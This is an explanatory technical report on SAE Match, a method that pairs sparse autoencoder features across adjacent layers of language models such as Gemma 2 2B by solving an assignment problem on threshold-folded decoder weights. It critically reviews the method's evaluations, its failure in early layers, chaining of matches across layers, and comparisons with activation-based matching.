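# SAE Match: pairing sparse autoencoder features across layers without input data

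## The problem of linking features between layers, and the matching step

SAE Match is a method for tracking concepts inside a language model from one layer to the next. It works on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that express a model's internal state at one layer as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many features have a meaning that can be put into words, such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency". Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the resulting dictionaries don't show which features in one layer correspond to which features in the next. SAE Match pairs these features by comparing the weights of the two SAEs, without running any text through the model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced the method and was published at the International Conference on Learning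 Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, the Google model in most of the SAE Match experiments, has 26 of them. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out normalisation, a layer does this:

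$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this view of a transformer. It is reasonable to compare layers because each one adds to the same vector. The vector after layer 13 is the vector after layer 12 plus the outputs of two blocks, so a direction that an early layer writes remains until a later block cancels it.

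A single coordinate of the stream is a poor unit of meaning because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using a separate but overlapping direction for each.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. For a hidden state $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $d$, it computes

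$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, which detects the feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$. The SAE's L0 is the average of that number over tokens. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, L0 lies between 59 and 141, out of 16,384 features.

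The function $\sigma$ in these SAEs is the JumpReLU, which has one learned threshold $\theta$ per feature:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU into SAEs to fix a defect of the earlier ReLU, which zeroes only negative values. An encoder often produces a small positive number when a concept is absent, and the ReLU keeps it. Lowering the encoder bias removes these false activations, but it also lowers every genuine one, which makes the reconstruction too weak. JumpReLU uses a separate threshold that zeroes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged.

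### Why feature numbers do not carry over

The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, each on the hidden states of its own layer, and listed matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, but also added some models that span several layers.

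Training does not fix the order of an SAE's features. Swapping features 500 and 501 in the layer-12 SAE, by exchanging their encoder rows, encoder biases, thresholds and decoder columns, leaves every reconstruction and the training loss unchanged. The number 500 is only a storage position, so feature 500 may concern court citations at layer 12 and something unrelated at layer 13. Crosscoders avoid this problem because they learn one dictionary for several layers at once. With separately trained SAEs, the features have to be matched after training.

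*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Feature 500 at layer 12 and feature 500 at layer 13 therefore presumably began training as the same random vector. But little of this shared order seems to survive training. When Balagansky and colleagues paired features by number, the error between the paired weights was high for every set of SAE parameters.

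The seed may matter more for which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Only 42% of the features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. They concluded that the positive results of SAE Match likely depend on the common seed. This seems reasonable, since SAEs trained on adjacent layers with different seeds would differ because of the seed as well as the layer, making their features harder to match.

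### Similar weights, similar meaning

Balagansky and colleagues hypothesize that two features, one from each layer, probably have similar meanings if the squared error between their weights is low. The comparison may use encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both.

The residual stream makes this plausible. If the blocks of layer 13 don't change how a concept is represented, the concept keeps its direction, and two SAEs that both find it should learn nearly the same decoder vector. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) reasoned the same way in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, but gave two reasons for doubt. The internal organisation of the stream might drift over several layers, so that the same direction no longer has the same meaning, and an analysis of weights ignores the text the model processes. They tried the cosine similarity of decoder vectors (the cosine of the angle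 between them) on GPT-2 small, but dropped it after unpromising early results.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) raise a mathematical objection as well. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, they proved that similarity of decoder vectors and similarity of activations can vary independently, even in SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly. Two features can share a decoder vector and never be active on the same input. This could happen when an SAE splits a concept into several features that write the same direction on different inputs. Two features with perpendicular decoder vectors can also have activations that always rise and fall together. The proof concerns two SAEs trained at the same place in a model, but moving one of them a layer later doesn't rule these cases out. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and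 colleagues (2026) make the related practical point that a high cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

The hypothesis is therefore an assumption about how trained SAEs happen to turn out. It cannot be proved from the weights alone, so support for it has to come from tests.

### From two decoder matrices to a permutation

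The matching step takes two decoder matrices of equal size and returns a permutation, a reordering that pairs every feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other. Write $a_1, \dots, a_F$ for the decoder vectors at layer A and $b_1, \dots, b_F$ for those at layer B. The aim is to find the permutation $\pi$ with the lowest total squared error:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert a_i - b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 .$$

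Expanding the square gives three sums:

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_i \lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 \;-\; 2\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} .$$

The sum over the $a_i$ does not involve $\pi$. The sum over the $b_{\pi(i)}$ appears to, but a permutation visits every $b$ exactly once, so reordering only shuffles the terms and the total stays put. That leaves the inner products, and minimising the squared error is the same as maximising

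$$\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} .$$

In matrix form, Balagansky and colleagues look for the permutation matrix $P$ that maximises $\langle P,\; W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(A)\top} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(B)} \rangle_F$. The product of the two decoder matrices has $a_i \cdot b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. $P$ selects one entry in each row and each column, and the inner product sums the selected entries.

Lieberum and colleagues kept every decoder vector at length 1 during training, so for these SAEs the inner product equals the cosine, and matching vectors without rescaling them compares only their directions. Parameter folding, the rescaling step that SAE Match adds, gives the vectors different lengths. The equivalence still holds for complete permutations, but a single feature's closest partner may no longer be the one with the largest inner product. Balagansky and colleagues also compare encoder weights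 in their experiments, which changes the score of each pair but not the form of the problem.

With 16,384 features, the table has about 268 million entries, and the number of possible permutations has roughly 62,000 digits, far too many to try one by one. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost (or the highest total score) is the linear assignment problem, which exact algorithms such as the Hungarian algorithm solve without trying every permutation. Their running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

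A simpler rule would assign each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other layer. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library with a standard assignment solver, has a small cost table that shows the difference. Here the rows stand for three features of layer A and the columns for three features of layer B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

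Under the nearest-neighbour rule, A1 and A2 are both matched to B2, and B1 is left unmatched. The solver pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 5. It does not pair A2 with B2, although that match is perfect (cost 0), because A1 would then have a much worse partner and the total would be at least 6. Whether two features are paired therefore depends on all the other features as well.

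The two rules disagree less in practice than this table suggests. Paulo and Belrose compared them on their differently seeded SAEs and found that the solver gave the vast majority of features a partner as similar as their nearest neighbour. They still preferred the assignment because the nearest-neighbour rule can match many features to the same one. Later work from the SAE Match group, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), instead matches each feature to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

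### The precedent: aligning two whole networks

Matching by permutation comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which aimed to merge two separately trained networks by averaging their weights. Averaging fails if unit 7 in one network has the same function as unit 90 in the other, so they first reordered the hidden units of one network to line up with the other's. One of their methods matched units by their activations on training data. Another compared only the weights, and it performed about as well and ran orders of magnitude faster.

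Weight matching for a whole network is much harder than the problem above. Reordering the units of a hidden layer shuffles the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard for more than two layers, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. They approximate a solution by fixing all layers but one, solving a linear assignment problem for that layer, and repeating this with other layers until nothing changes.

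SAE Match avoids this because an SAE has a single hidden layer, its dictionary. The other axis of each decoder matrix is made up of residual-stream coordinates, which both layers share. There is therefore only one permutation to find, and the solver finds the best one exactly.

On the other hand, there is less reason to expect a good match than in *Git Re-Basin*, where the networks perform the same task. Two SAEs from neighbouring layers reconstruct different hidden states, because the layer between them changes those states, so even the best permutation may match features poorly.

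### What "data-free" covers

"Without input data" describes only the matching step. Someone who already has the SAEs can match their features without another run over text, but training the SAEs takes data. Lieberum and colleagues trained each 16,384-feature SAE on the hidden states of 4 billion tokens, and the whole collection required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Balagansky and colleagues also used data to test the method. They drew 100 examples from each of three datasets (web text, code and Wikipedia articles), cut them to 1,024 tokens, and measured how well matched features predict hidden states. For the features' meanings, they relied on descriptions that GPT-4o had written for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.

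Matching features without input data avoids considerable computation and storage, judging by a study of GPT-2 small. Balcells and colleagues matched features by activation statistics, running 10 million tokens through a model with 12 layers and 24,576 features per layer. They computed four measures for every pair of features in adjacent layers, including the correlation of the two activations and, of the tokens that activated at least one of the features, the share that activated both. There were more than 6 billion pairs, and the results took up about 100 gigabytes. Storing the 3 trillion activations was not feasible, so they accumulated running totals batch by batch. Even with this much data, there was little evidence for most pairs. Between layers 4 and 5, about 86% of pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer.

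Activation statistics take more computation, but they directly measure whether two features are active on the same tokens, which decoder weights do not show. They can also be asymmetric, for instance by recording how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.

### Two limits of a one-to-one pairing

A permutation can only match dictionaries of the same size. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs with 65,536 features for every layer of the 2B model. Pairing one of these one-to-one with a 16,384-feature SAE would leave three quarters of the larger dictionary's features unmatched. SciPy's solver accepts such a rectangular table, but its output is not a permutation.

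Dictionaries of equal size have the opposite problem, because every feature gets a partner even when none fits. Features without a good match may be common. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passing through to the next layer if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature there. By that strict standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share reached 80% in the later layers. An assignment solver would still find partners for all of them. Paulo and Belrose used the same kind of solver, and it matched a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations with a feature for characters inside longer, often non-English words, at a similarity of 0.10. A forced pair can also displace a good one, as happened to A2 in the table above.

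Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one matching does not capture every feature. Only the size of the error between two paired features indicates a bad match, not the permutation itself. This error depends on the scale of the weights, which differs from layer to layer.

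## Rescaling by thresholds, and tests of matches between adjacent layers

Balagansky and colleagues use parameter folding so that the matching takes into account the JumpReLU thresholds as well as the directions of the decoder vectors. Before matching, they move each feature's threshold into its encoder and decoder weights, so that all thresholds become 1.

### Moving the threshold into the weights

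Take one feature with encoder vector $w$, encoder bias $\beta$, threshold $\theta$ and decoder vector $d$. Folding replaces them with

$$w' = \frac{w}{\theta}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{\theta}, \qquad d' = \theta\, d, \qquad \theta' = 1 .$$

Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Before folding, the feature computes $z = w \cdot x + \beta$, is active if $z > \theta$, and then adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction. After folding, it computes $z/\theta$ and is active if $z/\theta > 1$, which is the same condition because $\theta$ is positive. It then adds $(z/\theta)(\theta d) = z\,d$. The activation is now measured in units of the threshold.

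The same cancellation works with any positive number in place of $\theta$, so every feature has a scale that the SAE's behaviour does not determine. Anyone who compares weights has to choose that scale. Lieberum and colleagues kept decoder vectors at length 1, whereas folding sets thresholds to 1, which makes each decoder vector's length equal to its old threshold.

This scale is preferred because hidden states grow as they pass through the model. Balagansky and colleagues plotted the average norm (length) of the hidden states at each layer next to the mean threshold of that layer's SAE, and both rise with depth. They argue that without folding, two matched features can have almost the same decoder vector but activations of very different sizes, so they contribute differently to the reconstructions. Folding puts the error between two decoder vectors on the scale of the hidden states, and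 no text is needed to measure that scale.

Some of this growth comes from the way the SAEs were prepared. Lieberum and colleagues divided the hidden states at each layer by a constant $C$, chosen to give them a mean squared norm of 1, and trained the SAE on the result. They then multiplied the thresholds by $C$ so that the SAE would work on raw hidden states, but left the length of the decoder vectors unchanged. Even if training had produced identical thresholds at every layer, the released thresholds would grow in proportion to the norm of the hidden states.

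### How folding changes the pairing

For two features with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$ and thresholds $\theta_i$ and $\phi_j$, the inner product after folding is

$$(\theta_i a_i) \cdot (\phi_j b_j) = \theta_i\,\phi_j\,(a_i \cdot b_j).$$

Folding therefore multiplies each pair's inner product by both features' thresholds. A pair with high thresholds counts for more in the total, so the solver will assign poor partners to low-threshold features if that improves the match of a high-threshold one.

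So growth from layer to layer cannot affect a matching based on decoder vectors alone. Suppose all thresholds are 2 at one layer and 3 at the next. Every inner product is multiplied by 6, and the best permutation stays the same. Only differences between thresholds within a layer can change it. The growth of hidden states explains why folded errors are on a more natural scale, but not why folding should produce better matches.

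This example, invented for this report, shows how the pairing can change. Four decoder vectors of length 1 lie in a plane. In one layer, $a_1$ is at 0 degrees and $a_2$ is at 79 degrees. In the next, $b_1$ is at 53 degrees and $b_2$ is at 26 degrees. Features $a_1$ and $b_1$ have a threshold of 1, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ have a threshold of 4.

| Pair | Angle between them | Inner product, unfolded | Inner product, folded |
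|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, $b_1$ | 53° | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $a_1$, $b_2$ | 26° | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| $a_2$, $b_1$ | 26° | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| $a_2$, $b_2$ | 53° | 0.60 | 9.63 |

Unfolded matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 1.80, against 1.20 for the other pairing. Folded matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 10.2 against 7.2, although each feature has a possible partner at half the angle. So folding can match features whose directions are further apart when the thresholds differ enough.

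We can't tell from the formula alone whether folding improves the matching. It should help if a concept keeps its typical strength from one layer to the next, because similar thresholds are then evidence that two features represent the same concept, but it adds noise if thresholds mostly reflect accidents of training.

Very low thresholds cause a separate problem, because dividing by them makes the encoder weights very large. Dead features (those that are never active) can have thresholds near zero. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes nearly the same rescaling as a way to initialise an SAE whose features all share one activation function. To avoid this problem, it raises any threshold below a tenth of the median to that level. The folding formula in SAE Match has no such minimum.

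### The set-up and the grading

In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues matched features on the encoder weights, decoder weights and biases together.

To judge whether matched features mean the same thing, the researchers gave pairs of Neuronpedia descriptions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to grade each pair 1 (different), 2 (maybe the same) or 3 (the same). They first used the larger GPT-4o, then switched for speed after seeing no significant difference. Each experiment involved about 1,600 gradings, from 100 paths of matched features across 16 layers. With about 100 pairs per layer, the share of pairs receiving a given grade has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when that share is near one half.

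The paper defines the top grade as identical meanings, but the grader is told to judge only whether the two descriptions are "about the same things". In one worked example from the grader's instructions, "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" receive the top grade of 3. The grader also never sees the text on which the features are active, so an error in a description carries over into the grade.

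A second measure, the Matching Score, does use activations. The paper defines it as the probability that two paired features are active together, but doesn't specify which tokens are counted. Roughly 70 of 16,384 features are active on a typical token, so an average feature is active on less than half a percent of tokens. The score therefore presumably counts only tokens on which at least one of the pair is active.

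### Folded against unfolded matching

Balagansky and colleagues compared pairing features in adjacent layers by number, by unfolded matching and by folded matching. Folded matching had the lowest total error between folded weights. It searches for the permutation that minimises this error, so no other permutation can do better on this measure. The result confirms that folding changes the pairing, but it cannot show that the new pairs are better.

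The gradings are better evidence because the solver does not optimise them. Folded matching produced more pairs with similar descriptions than unfolded matching and had a higher Matching Score. Balagansky and colleagues counted the lower error as support for folding in an earlier version of the paper, but in the main text of the conference version they base that claim on the gradings.

### Choosing the weights, and reading the error

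For layers 19 and 20, Balagansky and colleagues also tried matching on the encoder or the decoder alone. Decoder-only matching had about the same Matching Score as matching on both, while encoder-only matching did poorly. They left the reasons to future work. One plausible reason is that an encoder vector must respond to its own feature but not to others that overlap with it, so it depends on the rest of the dictionary, which differs between the two SAEs.

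This result suggests that, when the matching uses both encoder and decoder weights, some of the benefit of folding may come from giving more weight to the decoder, which is the more useful of the two. Folding multiplies the decoder inner products by the thresholds and divides the encoder inner products by them, so thresholds above 1 shift the weight towards the decoder. The thresholds seem to be mostly above 1, since errors on the folded scale were lower for the encoder and higher for the decoder. Comparing folded and unfolded matching on decoder weights alone would separate this effect from any other benefit of folding.

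The error of an individual pair is related to the quality of the match. When Balagansky and colleagues sorted the pairs from layers 19 and 20 by decoder error, one pair at the low end matched a feature for "references to sports players, particularly their stats and achievements" to one for "references to players and their performance statistics in sports contexts". Towards the high end, a feature for linguistic structures was matched to one for "references to historical events and timelines". Feature pairs that the grader called the same tended to have lower errors in all three pairs of layers that they examined.

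No single cut-off for a good match works across all layers, though. The charts of decoder error run to about 0.01 for layers 11 and 12, 0.04 for layers 19 and 20, and 0.1 for layers 23 and 24. An error of 0.01 would be among the worst for layers 11 and 12 but among the better ones for layers 23 and 24.

Folding creates the same problem inside a single layer. In the invented example, the pairs $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ are both 53 degrees apart, but the squared error after folding is 0.8 for the first pair and 12.7 for the second. Two features with low thresholds will have a low error even if their directions are quite different, so it helps to check the cosine as well when using the folded error to discard bad matches.

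### Skipping a layer

A further test uses the matches to predict hidden states. The procedure is to encode the hidden state at layer $t$ with that layer's SAE, reorder the activations according to the permutation, and decode them with the SAE of layer $t+1$:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}\, P\, f^{(t)}(x^{(t)}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)} .$$

The approximation replaces the true hidden state at layer $t+1$, so the model skips the computation between layers $t$ and $t+1$. Balagansky and colleagues measured how much this increased the model's cross-entropy loss, its error in predicting the next token. They also measured explained variance, the share of the true hidden state's variation that the approximation reproduces.

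The paper's printed formula for explained variance appears to contain a mistake. It divides the variance of the difference $\hat{x}^{(t+1)} - x^{(t+1)}$ by the variance of $x^{(t+1)}$, so a perfect approximation would score 0, yet the paper treats higher values as better. Lieberum and colleagues call nearly the same ratio the "fraction of variance unexplained". The intended measure is almost certainly 1 minus the printed ratio.

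From about layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way raised the loss only slightly. The increase was smallest on web text, and the results on code got worse at the last layer. Balagansky and colleagues concluded that matched features have similar meanings. They also ran the test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and included a few example paths, as evidence that the method is not specific to Gemma 2. The evidence from Llama is much more limited than that from Gemma 2, because it covers loss and explained variance but not the gradings of meaning.

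How much a small increase in loss proves depends on the alternatives. The paper describes three:

- **Layer drop:** pass the hidden state at layer $t$ on unchanged, with no SAE involved.
- **Current reconstruction:** compute layer $t+1$ as usual and replace its hidden state with its own SAE's reconstruction. Nothing is skipped, so this measures the damage done by the SAE alone.
- **Previous reconstruction:** skip the layer and use the plain SAE reconstruction from layer $t$, without any matching.

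The most important comparison is with the previous reconstruction, which differs from SAE Match only in leaving out the permutation and the second decoder. Folded matching explains less variance than the previous reconstruction in the early layers and eventually reaches the same level in the later layers. In a separate experiment on layers 20 and 21, matching also gave a higher loss than the plain reconstruction.

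This is somewhat expected, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the hidden state at layer $t$ is already a good approximation of the one at layer $t+1$. If the second SAE were a reordered copy of the first, encoding, permuting and decoding would return exactly the plain reconstruction. To approximate layer $t+1$ better than that reconstruction does, the matched features would have to capture how the layer changes each feature, and these results give no evidence that they do.

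The test shows that, in later layers, replacing the decoder vectors of the active features with those of their partners leaves the reconstruction about as useful as before. This would not happen if most partners pointed in unrelated directions. But the test cannot show that two matched features have the same meaning, or that the matching reveals anything about what the skipped layer does.

The same limit applies to a variant in which Balagansky and colleagues swapped only some of the features. They used the new decoder vectors for pairs with errors below a cut-off and kept the old ones for the rest. Explained variance was generally higher when the swapped pairs had low errors, and they concluded that the error reflects semantic similarity. However, with folded weights, swapping one feature changes the reconstruction by its activation times the difference between the two decoder vectors. A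 low error means that this difference is small, so the swap will hardly alter the reconstruction whatever the two features mean.

### The failure in the early layers

Almost no matched pairs received the top grade before about layer 10, but the share rises after that. The Matching Score follows a similar pattern but does not drop to zero, so some early matches predict which features are active. The conference version of the paper states that SAE Match "fails to align similar features in the initial layers".

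Balagansky and colleagues first blamed the fall in grades on the descriptions. Features in early layers may respond to several unrelated things, and a Neuronpedia description may cover only one of them. Two features could then match well even though their descriptions mention different parts of what they respond to. This would explain why the grades fall further than the Matching Score, and it would mean that the failure is partly due to how the matches were measured.

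In the conference version, Balagansky and colleagues give a different main explanation, the uneven L0 of the early SAEs. The SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 have L0 values of 141, 59 and 125. An SAE that uses 141 features per token probably divides a hidden state differently from one that uses 59, and a one-to-one pairing cannot merge or split features. To test this explanation, they chose other Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 values as similar as possible from layer to layer, and explained variance improved significantly.

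Uneven L0 can't fully explain the poor early matches. The SAEs for layers 5 to 9 have L0 values of 68, 70, 69, 71 and 73, which are as even as those anywhere later in the model, yet the top grade was still rare there. The test with similar L0 measured only explained variance, so it doesn't show that the early matches became better in meaning. The remaining possible explanations for layers 5 to 9 are that the descriptions are poor and that early layers really do change their features more. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Balcells and colleagues found the most feature turnover in the later layers, though they used a strict test based on activations.

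L0 also matters in later layers. Balagansky and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test with five SAEs of different L0 values at each of layers 20 and 21. The explained variance of the matched approximation peaked at an L0 of about 70. They suggest that SAEs with fewer active features reconstruct the hidden state too poorly, and that with more than 100, matching them all correctly becomes harder and bad matches push the estimate in the wrong direction. The plain reconstructions, which involve no matching, had no such peak.

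SAE Match describes an L0 of 70 as an optimal level of sparsity, but the loss kept improving as L0 increased, for the matched approximation as well as for the plain ones. The peak at 70 also comes from five settings at a single pair of layers, so 70 is a reasonable starting point for similar SAEs but may not carry over to other models or dictionary sizes.

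## Following features through many layers

A match between adjacent layers links a feature to its partner in the next layer. To follow the feature further, Balagansky and colleagues chain the matches, which they call composition. If feature 500 at layer 12 pairs with feature 7 at layer 13, which pairs with feature 9,031 at layer 14, then composition links feature 500 to feature 9,031.

### Chaining the permutations

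In matrix form, for layers A, B and C in that order,

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\,P^{(A \to B)} .$$

The 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B form 325 pairs, and any pair can be linked by composing some of the 25 matchings between adjacent layers. The alternative is to solve a separate assignment problem for the two layers directly. Balagansky and colleagues treat direct matching as exact and composition as an approximation, which they expected to get worse as the distance between layers grows.

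A chain of matched features is correct only if every link is correct. If each link is correct with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a chain of $k$ links is correct with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, that is 59% for five links and 35% for ten. Because a permutation matches every feature to one in the next layer, a chain also continues after its concept has disappeared, linking to unrelated features.

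A feature followed through many layers can drift even when each match between adjacent layers is good. Suppose its decoder vector turns by 20 degrees at every layer, each time in an unrelated direction. The cosines multiply, so after five layers the cosine with the original vector is about $0.94^5 = 0.73$, an angle of 43 degrees.

Gradual drift also favors chaining, since each link only has to cover 20 degrees, compared with 43 for a direct match. The direct permutation has the lowest total error by construction, but whether it also matches features better by meaning has to be tested.

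### Similarity over about five layers

Balagansky and colleagues ran this test starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They matched the features of each starting layer to those of every later layer, both directly and by composition, and had GPT-4o mini grade the pairs of descriptions as before. Similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Composition gave adequate results for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from direct matching for layers farther apart.

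The comparison helps show whether the decline occurs because the concept disappears or because the chain fails to follow it. Where direct matching still finds a partner with a similar description and the chain does not, the concept is still present and the failure is in the chain.

The decline is gradual, so "about five layers" is not a fixed limit. Only five layers follow layer 20, so the test from that starting point could not have shown features persisting longer. All three starting points also come after the early layers where even adjacent matches mostly fail, so the test does not measure persistence in those layers.

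The paper's appendix shows composed paths for the first four features of layer 20, followed to layer 25, and for four features of Llama 3.1 8B, followed from layer 10 to layer 28. Choosing the first four by number is fair because the numbering is arbitrary. On their conference poster, Balagansky and colleagues illustrate a match with a feature for "phrases related to numerical values or metrics" and one for "numerical data and statistical information". The two clearly share a topic, but a dictionary of 16,384 features probably has many number features, and descriptions this broad would fit several of them.

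### An independent comparison

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tested weight-based matching against a method of their own that uses activations. Their method represents a feature by the 500 tokens on which it is most active, weighted by the strength of the activation. To compare features from two layers, it takes the hidden states of the later layer at both sets of tokens, so that all the points lie in one space. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the least total cost of moving one weighted set of points onto the other:

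$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \lVert z_p - z_q \rVert .$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are hidden states from the two sets, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight that moves from $z_p$ to $z_q$. Each feature's partner is the feature at the smallest distance.

For each pair of layers, the researchers sampled 100 features from the later layer and used every method to match those same features to ones in the earlier layer. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, captioned each feature based on the text that activates it, then rated each matched pair of captions as similar, maybe similar or different. The researchers repeated the evaluation five times, and the table gives the average percentage of pairs judged similar. "Cosine" is the later method from the SAE Match group, which matches each feature to its nearest neighbour by the cosine of their decoder vectors.

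| Model and layers | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained | Cosine, direct | Cosine, chained | Activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 55.6 | – | 66.2 | – | 68.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 13 | 17.2 | – | 20.4 | – | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 to 25 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 33.6 |
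| Gemma 2 2B, 0 to 25 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.8 |

The GPT-2 rows test SAE Match more closely, because those SAEs were trained on the residual stream. Between layers 5 and 6, cosine matching does about as well as the activation-based method. The 2-point gap is smaller than the difference between two runs of the activation-based method, which scored 72.2% on the same features in a later experiment. The published intervals of about ±2 points cover only variation between the five evaluations. Sampling only 100 features adds a standard error of about 5 points.

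Over six layers, direct matching found a similar partner for about a fifth of the features, but chaining did so for only 7 or 8%. The lower rate for chaining is roughly what would be expected if errors multiply across links. If every link succeeded as often as the one from layer 5 to layer 6, a chain of six would succeed 3% of the time for SAE Match and 8% for cosine matching. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, however, chaining gave SAE Match a higher score than direct matching did, although both scores were low.

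The large gap on Gemma is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs there. An MLP output contains only what one block adds to the residual stream, so it need not include concepts the stream already carries. Decoder vectors from successive MLP outputs may therefore have little in common even if the concepts persist. The 17.2% figure is evidence against using SAE Match on MLP outputs, but it doesn't measure how well the method works on Gemma's residual stream.

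A second problem with the baseline is its matching rule. Cao and colleagues describe their version of SAE Match as a distance between threshold-scaled decoder vectors, but they pick the nearest neighbour instead of solving for a permutation. This should matter little for plain cosines. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two rules on SAEs trained with different seeds and found nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. The choice can matter a lot when vectors differ in length, because the lengths drop out of the comparison only in a complete permutation. A nearest-neighbour rule is biased toward short vectors. If $a$ has length 1, a candidate of length 1 at an angle of 65 degrees has a squared distance of 1.15, while a candidate of almost zero length has a squared distance of about 1 in any direction. The original SAE Match does not have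 this bias, so the baseline may understate how well the method works.

The baseline's thresholds are also estimates. For each feature, Cao and colleagues used the smallest positive activation in a sample of text. Their GPT-2 SAEs have no learned thresholds, because they keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token.

The choice of judge probably also favours the activation-based method. That method matches features by the tokens on which they are most active, and the judge's captions come from the text that activates each feature most strongly. Cross-entropy loss and explained variance would be more neutral measures, but they barely differ between the methods. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the loss after swapping in the matched features was 2.74784 for the activation-based method and 2.74781 for SAE Match, even though the judgements differed by 41 points. Swapping a small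 sample of features presumably changes too little of the reconstruction to show a difference.

### Where a feature comes from

A path of matched features shows where similar features occur, but not which part of the model produced them. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues investigated this in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They start from a feature in the residual stream after a layer and use cosine similarity between decoder vectors to look for its closest match in each of the residual stream before that layer, the output of its attention block and the output of its MLP. The matching is many-to-one, so several later features can share a predecessor.

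The three best cosines suggest an origin for the feature:

| Match in the previous residual stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | inherited unchanged |
| high | high | inherited and processed by the block |
| low | high | newborn, created by the block |
| low | low | unexplained by cosine similarity |

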